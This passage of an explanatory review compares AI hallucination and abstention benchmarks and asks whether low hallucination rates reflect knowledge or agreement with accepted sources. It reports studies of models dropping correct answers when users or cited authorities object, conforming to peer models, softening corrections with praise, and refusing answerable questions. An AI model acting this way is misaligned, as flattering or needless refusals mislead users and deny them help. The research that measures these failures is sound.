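What a model remembers therefore affects what it searches for, which is a reason to keep measuring its memory. But accuracy scores like these don't show whether the models replaced right answers with wrong ones or declined to give answers they couldn't confirm, as a cautious assistant sometimes should.

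### Questions about things that do not exist

On some tests, abstaining is the only right response. PhantomBench, by Jung and Gonen, asks about more than 60,000 invented terms and names. A program makes them by recombining parts of real ones. For example, it turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" and made up a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". The program discards any results that appear in a collection of more than two trillion tokens of text.

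Jung and Gonen define their hallucination rate as the share of questions on which the model does anything other than abstain. Because no correct answer is possible, AA-Omniscience's formula and the error rate would both give the same number. The rates still measure different things because the questions differ. AA-Omniscience's questions all have answers, so a model must notice that it lacks a particular fact about a real thing, while on PhantomBench it only has to notice that a name is unfamiliar.

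The rate is also reported without an accuracy figure, so a program that refused every question would get a perfect score. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had a rate of 7.3%, which can't be meaningfully compared with Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% on AA-Omniscience.

Among the six models that Jung and Gonen tested on the full set, the rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Models that often abstained on invented things also tended to abstain often on real ones, so Llama's good result may partly reflect a general tendency to abstain. Larger models and reasoning models were often no better than small ones. The newest commercial models in the study were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, so the results don't cover today's leading models.

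The wording of the question also mattered. On average, the six models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when Jung and Gonen asked whether a thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when they asked what it meant. Asking what something means implies that it exists, and the models often accepted that premise.

Some of those answers may be less bad than the score implies. One of the invented terms, "levamisole dermatitis", combines the name of a real drug with the word for skin inflammation, so a doctor could reasonably guess what it would mean. PhantomBench counts any explanation of the term as a hallucination.

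### Invented things and obscure ones

Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts can stand in for rare real ones, which are harder to collect. Fan and colleagues have evidence against this. In a separate experiment, they used the same templates to write 350 short questions about made-up artworks and papers and about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models tended to abstain on the made-up items and guess on the obscure ones.

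Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves enough of a trace in the training text to prompt a guess but not enough to make the guess right, whereas an invented item leaves none. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account, in which guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has some chance of being correct.

The two findings can both be true if questions about invented things predict which models abstain more, but not how often they abstain on obscure facts. A test whose questions have real answers, such as AA-Omniscience, is a better guide to how often they do.

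### Unknown answers, false premises and missing context

AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) covers more reasons to abstain. Its 20 datasets span six situations, according to *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026): nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, it lacks necessary context, its intent is unclear, the model's information is out of date, or the matter is subjective. Most of these come up every day in chatbot use, but AA-Omniscience tests none of them directly.

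AbstentionBench also includes answerable questions, so it can penalise needless refusals. Its main measures are:

- abstention recall = unanswerable questions on which the model abstained ÷ all unanswerable questions
- abstention precision = abstentions on unanswerable questions ÷ all abstentions
- abstention F1 = the harmonic mean of the two

PhantomBench's hallucination rate is 100% minus recall. Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions. A model that refuses everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%. A model that abstains on 70 unanswerable questions and 10 answerable ones has a recall of 70%, a precision of 87.5% and an F1 of 78%. The second model has the higher F1, but the first does better on PhantomBench's measure, with a hallucination rate of 0% against 30%. Even the F1 of 67% is generous for a model that never answers.

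Pan and colleagues report that AbstentionBench found no direct relationship between a model's abstention F1 and its accuracy. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues found that larger models answered more questions correctly on AA-Omniscience but did not consistently guess less.

Pan and colleagues also trained two small open models to abstain and compared them with three leading commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. On questions whose answer nobody knows, their eight-billion-parameter system had a higher F1 than all three. This result needs some caution because the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, assigned the rewards in training and graded the test, so the small system may have learned what that grader accepts. In an earlier check by the benchmark's makers, the grader agreed with human judgments only 82.3% of the time.

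### Easy questions, asked again and again

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests a different weakness. It has 544 elementary tasks with text or images, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in families of four close variants. The strictest score counts a family only if the model gets every variant right on repeated attempts.

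The top five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and, given four tries, solved every family at least once. But they were fully consistent on only 80.5% to 92.4% of families. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

Rojas concludes that about one easy question in thirteen trips up the best model. That figure is the share of question families with at least one failure, and the chance of a wrong answer on any single attempt is much lower. If a family takes 16 answers (four variants, four times each) and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, a model will get all 16 right only 72% of the time (0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72). The best model did much better than that, so its mistakes must cluster in a few families.

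The exam is weak evidence about hallucination in AA-Omniscience's sense. It counts a refusal as a failure, just like a wrong answer, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which AA-Omniscience doesn't test. It does show a weakness of tests that ask each question once, as AA-Omniscience now does, because a model that answers correctly on one run may not on the next.

The choice of tasks may also have helped OpenAI a little. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting task only if at least one of five models had failed it. Two of those models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the set may contain more tasks that Google's and Anthropic's models tend to fail. The tasks will change, since Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit new ones until 15 December.

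### How far the rankings agree

GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon are all missing from AA-Omniscience's standings of 1 November, so the leaders of the two tests can't be compared. Older models allow some comparisons. Three of them took both AA-Omniscience and HalluHard:

| Model | AA-Omniscience accuracy | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers | HalluHard rate without search |
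|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 43% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 (with reasoning on HalluHard) | 39% | 81% | 56% | 64.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 58% | 79.5% |

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate puts these models in the opposite order to HalluHard. Accuracy and the share of answers that were wrong both put them in the same order as HalluHard. This makes sense because correct claims lower a model's rate on HalluHard, and a model that knows more makes more of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 did well on AA-Omniscience by abstaining, which gets no credit on HalluHard. But with only three models, a complete reversal would happen by chance one time in six.

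The rankings also reverse when models answer from a document. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* asks models about a figure that is missing from a long document and checks whether they invent evidence for it. In August 2026, GPT-5.5 avoided this on 98.1% of 204 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 on 81.4%. On AA-Omniscience their hallucination rates were 86%, 50% and about 36%, so the model that guessed most from memory was the most reliable when given a document. The gap of about three questions between GPT-5.5 and Gemini could be chance, but Claude's deficit is too large for that.

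*HalluWorld* (2026), which asks questions about artificial worlds whose state is known, shows a milder version of the same thing. On the hardest part of its grid-world test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning hallucinated at nearly the same rate, 17.1% (the third-lowest) and 17.8%. But on AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5's rate was more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.7, the next version.

Rankings agree better between tests of the same kind. Llama 3.1 8B had a much lower hallucination rate than Gemma 2 9B on KGHaluBench, where models answer questions about real things from memory, and it also had the lower rate on PhantomBench. Both tests reward a model for declining when it lacks the information to answer, whereas HALC-Bench requires it to read a document and notice that something is missing. A company choosing a model to answer questions about its own contracts would learn more from a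 test like HALC-Bench. It might have rejected GPT-5.5 if it had looked only at AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate.

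## Knowledge of facts or agreement with accepted opinion?

A low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience cannot show that a model knows the facts independently of what it has read, because the benchmark's reference answers also come from published sources.

### Four meanings of "independent grounding"

To claim that a model's answers have independent grounding can mean any of four things:

| Meaning | What the model has to do | Does AA-Omniscience test it? |
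|---|---|---|
| Answering unaided | Answer with no search, tools or documents | Yes, directly |
| Resisting common error | Give the true answer where most people or most texts give a false one | Only by accident, if such questions are in the set and their reference answers are true |
| Holding firm under pressure | Keep a right answer when a user or a cited authority disputes it | No, since each question stands alone |
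| Having evidence of its own | Rely on a measurement, an observation or a calculation, not only on what others have written | Hardly, since the questions ask for facts to recall |

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. A model that repeats a textbook error from memory answers unaided but does not resist common error. A model that never changes its answer when a user objects may also keep its wrong answers. A model that runs a program to check its output has evidence of its own, but it is no longer answering closed-book.

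### When the accepted answer is wrong

A model that tracks the truth and a model that tracks whatever claim dominates in writing would usually give the same answers to Jackson and colleagues' questions, and get the same grades, because the dominant claim is usually true. They would differ only on discordant questions, where the widely held or widely written answer is false.

Suppose that 30 of 3,000 questions are discordant, that the reference answer follows the accepted view on all 30, and that the two models respond identically to everything else:

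| | Accepted-view model | Truth-tracking model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,040 | 2,010 |
| Wrong | 288 | 318 |
| Abstained or partly correct | 672 | 672 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 67% |
| Hallucination rate | 288 / 960 = 30% | 318 / 990 = 32% |
| Net score | 58 | 56 |

The truth-tracking model looks worse on every measure. If someone corrected the 30 reference answers, the two models would swap scores.

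Better statistics would not reveal the problem, because statistical tests account for chance but not for errors in the reference answers. The two-point gap in the hallucination rate is within the margin of error, but in a question-by-question comparison, all 30 differences would favour the accepted-view model, so it would appear almost certainly better.

The truth-tracking model could avoid the penalty by abstaining on the 30 discordant questions. It would then have 2,010 correct answers and 288 wrong ones, for a hallucination rate of 29%, slightly lower than the accepted-view model's.

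On some discordant questions, popular belief is wrong and the reference book is right, so the truth-tracking model gains instead. If 15 of the 30 reference answers were true and 15 false, the two models would tie. A score is therefore weak evidence of which kind of model produced it, unless someone has counted the discordant questions and checked their reference answers. Jackson and colleagues give no such count.

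The number is probably small. Many questions in law and software ask what a statute or manual provides, and the official text largely settles those. A textbook could be wrong about anatomy, though, because the answers depend on human bodies. For example, one AA-Omniscience question asks how many arteries cross the pelvic brim to enter the lesser pelvis in adult males. Jackson and colleagues used the most recent version of each source where they could, which should have removed some errors that publishers had already corrected.

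### What a low rate does show

A low hallucination rate is good evidence that a model usually abstains when it cannot produce the reference answer, rather than offering a plausible guess. But if the reference answer is false and the model shares that false belief, its answer is marked correct, so the error is not counted as a hallucination.

A defender of the benchmark could reply that people normally learn things from reliable testimony. They know their birthdays from their parents and a birth certificate, and chemists look up most boiling points in a handbook instead of measuring them. If that is knowledge, a model that repeats reliable sources also knows the facts, and demanding independent grounds sets a standard that few people meet.

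This reply seems right for ordinary facts, but it does not settle how the model treats unreliable sources. The chemist has good reasons to trust the handbook over an anonymous forum post, and would accept a published correction. Training on text does not guarantee that a model will filter sources this way. According to *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), the fact that models reproduce common falsehoods is consistent with a training objective that has no built-in preference for truth. Developers can add that preference through their choice of data and later training. Discordant questions test whether they have succeeded.

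### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known set of discordant questions, is now five years old. It contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. One question is whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. The answer from GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was that it can help.

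Lin and colleagues distinguished two sources of error. GPT-3 gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812 (the correct answer is 152,643) because it had not learned multiplication well enough. Its answer about coughing was what they call an imitative falsehood, a false statement that the model's training text makes likely. A model that learns its training text better should make fewer errors of the first kind but could repeat more misconceptions.

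To find questions that models would answer falsely, TruthfulQA tried drafts on GPT-3 and dropped those the model consistently answered correctly, which left 437. Another 380 questions drew on that experience but were not tested.

The early results fitted the theory. The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest models were generally the least truthful. The smallest GPT-3 answered a question about what happens if you smash a mirror with a dull but true description of mirrors, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

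The 58% makes the model look better than it is, because "No comment" counts as truthful. A program that refused every question would have scored 100% and had a hallucination rate of zero. Lin and colleagues therefore also reported the share of answers that were both true and informative. The best model scored 21% on that measure, and the person scored 87%.

TruthfulQA itself relies on an accepted view of what is true. Lin and colleagues describe their standard of truth as similar to that of Wikipedia or scientific articles, and they supported each answer with a source. The benchmark can show whether a model follows popular belief or reputable publications, but not what it does when those publications are wrong. Two outside researchers disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers they checked, though Lin and colleagues suspect that the researchers made some of these judgments hastily and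 were mistaken.

The multiple-choice version had a different flaw. Several false options were often paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could do well by picking the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* showed that a simple set of rules could reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden. TruthfulQA's makers responded in January 2025 with *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, which pairs one true answer with one false one. Nearly all models did better on the new version, so they had probably not been exploiting the flaw.

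According to the same announcement, larger models no longer tended to give more false answers. The most capable models now often scored highest, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level. Even models that had only been pretrained seemed to improve with size. But they scored well below finished chatbots of similar general ability, which suggests that later training had made models more truthful as well as more knowledgeable.

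The wording of the answers in the two-option version also gives clues to which one is true. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit from September 2026, found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. This is natural in a test about myths, where the truth is often "No, it doesn't". A simple statistical model using six features of style, such as length and hedging, told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions. The audit produced a cleaned set of 476 pairs, on which the same method does little better than chance. Models rank in much the same order on the cleaned set, so the clues seem to have inflated scores more than they distorted comparisons between models.

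### Different models, same mistakes

TruthfulQA covers only misconceptions that its makers already knew about. To find others, researchers can look for wrong answers that many models share. Models that learned the same false claim should give the same wrong answer, whereas guesses by models that lack the fact should vary.

Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third if each had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

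Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, grading the others against its answers instead of the official ones. This raised the scores of most models weaker than the judge, because any mistake they shared with it counted as correct. It also penalised stronger models for being right where the judge was wrong, as in the example with 30 discordant questions. AA-Omniscience's grader uses a reference answer, so it can have this problem mainly where the reference answer is itself a common mistake.

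Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found even closer agreement in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If that average includes questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic, it overstates the overlap.

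A majority vote of the 15 models scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for anyone who already knows which model is best. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above their average.

They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group collectively "knows" the answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 15 models guessing independently at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

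When every model disagrees with the reference answer, the question may be flawed, and the models may not share a misconception. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten hardest questions, which at most one model got right. Two required a resolution that the models had not received, one depended on contested doctrine, and another had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

Models can also share habits unrelated to facts. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. No choice was right, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35. Some of the agreement on real questions may therefore come from shared habits in choosing among options. AA-Omniscience avoids this particular effect by having models write their own answers.

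The same study tested the "surprisingly popular" rule, a voting method designed for cases where the majority is wrong. It selects the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose a crowd votes on whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 60% say yes. The voters predicted on average that 80% would, because those who know the capital is Canberra expect others to get it wrong. "No" gets 40% of the vote instead of the predicted 20%, so the rule selects it.

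The surprisingly popular rule needs an informed minority that can foresee the majority's mistake. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no sign of a dependable informed minority among five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. Neither this rule nor any of four other ways of combining answers consistently beat a single response. When unsure, the models were better at predicting what other models would say than at identifying what was true. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* reports a similar result for code review, where the surprisingly popular rule and related rules were about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote.

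### When agreement is a useful check

Other experiments show that agreement between models can be strong evidence that an answer is correct, especially in mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model write 12 candidate solutions to each of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Choosing the model's own most frequent answer gave 36.7% accuracy, while choosing the answer favoured by a panel of separately trained models gave 56.7%. No method of choosing among these candidates could have done better, because the remaining problems had no correct candidate.

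The panel worked because wrong answers to a calculation can differ in endless ways, while the right answers are all the same. Liu calls the chance that every model agrees on one wrong answer the shared-error floor. It depends on how often the models are wrong together and on how often a wrong model lands on the most tempting wrong answer. Take four models that are each wrong 30% of the time, and suppose that half of each model's errors land on the tempting answer:

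- If they err independently, all four agree on that answer with probability (0.3 × 0.5)⁴, or about 0.05%.
- If they always err on the same questions, the probability is 0.3 × 0.5⁴, or about 1.9%.
- If they also always choose the tempting answer, it is 30%.

In Liu's tests, the floor was zero on the competition problems, 3.0% on GPQA's graduate science questions and 14.3% on the broader MMLU-Pro. The last two figures need some caution. The panel answered only 37% of GPQA's four-option questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from blind guessing.

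A correction for shared errors can show how much evidence agreement provides. If n models have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they carry about as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this to models that judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an error correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still right 93.3% of the time, though each was right about 92% of the time on its own. Their agreement was trustworthy mainly because each judge was accurate, and the second and third opinions added little.

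Voting among models is less accurate when weak models count as much as strong ones. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) found that the most common answer among seven models was right 88.6% of the time, while the best model scored 95.3%. Weighting each model by its record on other questions raised the group's accuracy to 96.2%, but this method requires a source outside the models for the right answers to those other questions.

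Unanimity is least reliable on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. The unanimous answers were wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 79.0% of the time on the much harder MedXpertQA.

### Pressure from users and cited authorities

A model that gives the right answer to a single question may abandon it when someone objects. To test this, Nee and colleagues used four-option questions with a follow-up message. If the model's first answer was right, the message expressed doubt, cited an authority or proposed a wrong option. If it was wrong, the message proposed the right one. Subtracting the share of right answers that a model gave up after a wrong suggestion from the share of wrong answers it corrected after a right one gives its selectivity:

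| Model | Gave up a right answer | Accepted a right correction | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7% | 59.0% | 54.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |

GPT-4o mini was the most resistant of the five, but it also rejected most valid corrections. A test that measured only resistance would have ranked it first. SmolLM3-3B accepted whatever the user proposed. All five models are old or very small, so the table is more useful as an illustration of the measure than as a guide to today's leading models.

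Gemma 3 4B abandoned right answers 36.5 percentage points more often when told that an expert, a trusted authority or a textbook disagreed than when the user merely expressed doubt. For Qwen3-4B, the difference was close to zero.

In ordinary use, a false claim is often part of a request for something else. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) placed false statements in such requests, such as one from a student who asks for study resources and mentions something a textbook says. The study covered five languages and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models challenged a false statement less often when the user credited it to a textbook rather than to a friend.

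Some deference to textbooks is reasonable, since they are right more often than friends are. But the models challenged false statements less often in these requests than when the user asked directly whether the statement was true, so they had information that they did not pass on. Overall, 65.3% of the replies to these requests contained some challenge, and 29.4% mixed a challenge with praise or confirmation.

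Many readers missed the reply's challenge to a false statement. In an experiment with 300 people, English and German speakers reliably moved towards the truth only when the reply said outright that the statement was wrong. Even then, English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% after an indirect challenge. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that affirmed the statement first and then challenged it indirectly had a significant effect.

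Pressure can also come from other models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) put models among seven peers, some of which backed a wrong answer. When no peer backed the right answer, models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed 7.1% of the time, and those with up to 4 billion conformed 27.8% of the time. A single dissenting peer reduced conformity in the large models but not in the small ones. The small models' conformity fell to 3.5% only when four of the seven peers backed the right answer. The small models seemed to follow the majority, which would make their answers unreliable on any question where accepted opinion differs from the facts.

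### A test that could separate truth from consensus

A better test would start with discordant questions whose true answers can be established without relying on the accepted text. Researchers could repeat a published calculation, run the code that a manual describes, or consult the original record behind a date that later books have copied wrongly. The model must also be able to find the true answer, either by reasoning or because some texts state it. Questions about events after the model's training are therefore unsuitable. The five open models that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested did no better than chance on them, and such failures do not show whether a model defers to opinion.

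Models can help find reference answers that may be wrong. *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university problems, checked 122 problems on which two models had given the same answer and contradicted the reference. Independent derivations confirmed errors in six. Such agreement was therefore a useful lead but usually a false alarm. The results can be sorted as in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), where expert reviewers attribute each apparent mistake to the model, the grader or the benchmark itself.

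Each discordant question then needs a matched ordinary question, similar in subject, difficulty and style, whose accepted answer is true. Otherwise, a model that rejected every accepted view would score highly. The matching should also keep the true answers from standing out by their wording, as they did in TruthfulQA.

A suitable score is the share of ordinary questions on which the model gives the accepted answer, minus the share of discordant questions on which it does so. Here are three imaginary models with 200 questions of each kind:

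| | Follows opinion | Rejects opinion | Tracks truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answer given, ordinary questions | 160 (80%) | 40 (20%) | 150 (75%) |
| Accepted answer given, discordant questions | 150 (75%) | 30 (15%) | 50 (25%) |
| Difference (points) | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Accuracy if the accepted answer always counts as right | 78% | 18% | 50% |

The margin of error for the truth-tracking model's difference is about 8.5 points, so 200 questions of each kind would be enough to distinguish that model from the other two. A model that refused every question would score zero. The researchers should also report how often each model gave the true answer to the discordant questions, since a model can avoid the accepted answer by abstaining or by making up a different answer.

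In a separate conversation, the researchers would ask what most reference works say. A model that reports the accepted answer there, but gives the true answer when asked for the truth, can distinguish accepted opinion from fact. To do this, it must describe a belief without endorsing it, which older models had difficulty doing. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) told models that the user held a false belief, then asked whether the user held it. On average, the models answered correctly only 54.4% of the time. When they failed, it was often because they corrected the belief or said the question could not be answered.

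The next stage would use fresh conversations in which a friend or a textbook disputes the model's answer, sometimes correctly and sometimes not, so that the model gets no credit for simply refusing to change its answer. Comparing the two sources would show how much a source's authority alone sways the model.

The last stage would supply evidence, such as raw measurements or a scan of the original record, with an irrelevant document as a control. *Unanimously Wrong* suggests that models respond differently to evidence than to a simple challenge. Telling a model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous medical answers, whereas retrieved counter-evidence overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong ones and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. To test whether a model can obtain its own evidence, the researchers would have to let it run the code or analyse the data, which a closed-book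 benchmark rules out.

The questions would need to be replaced regularly, because once a correction spreads, the true answer becomes the accepted one and a model can get it right by repeating accepted opinion.
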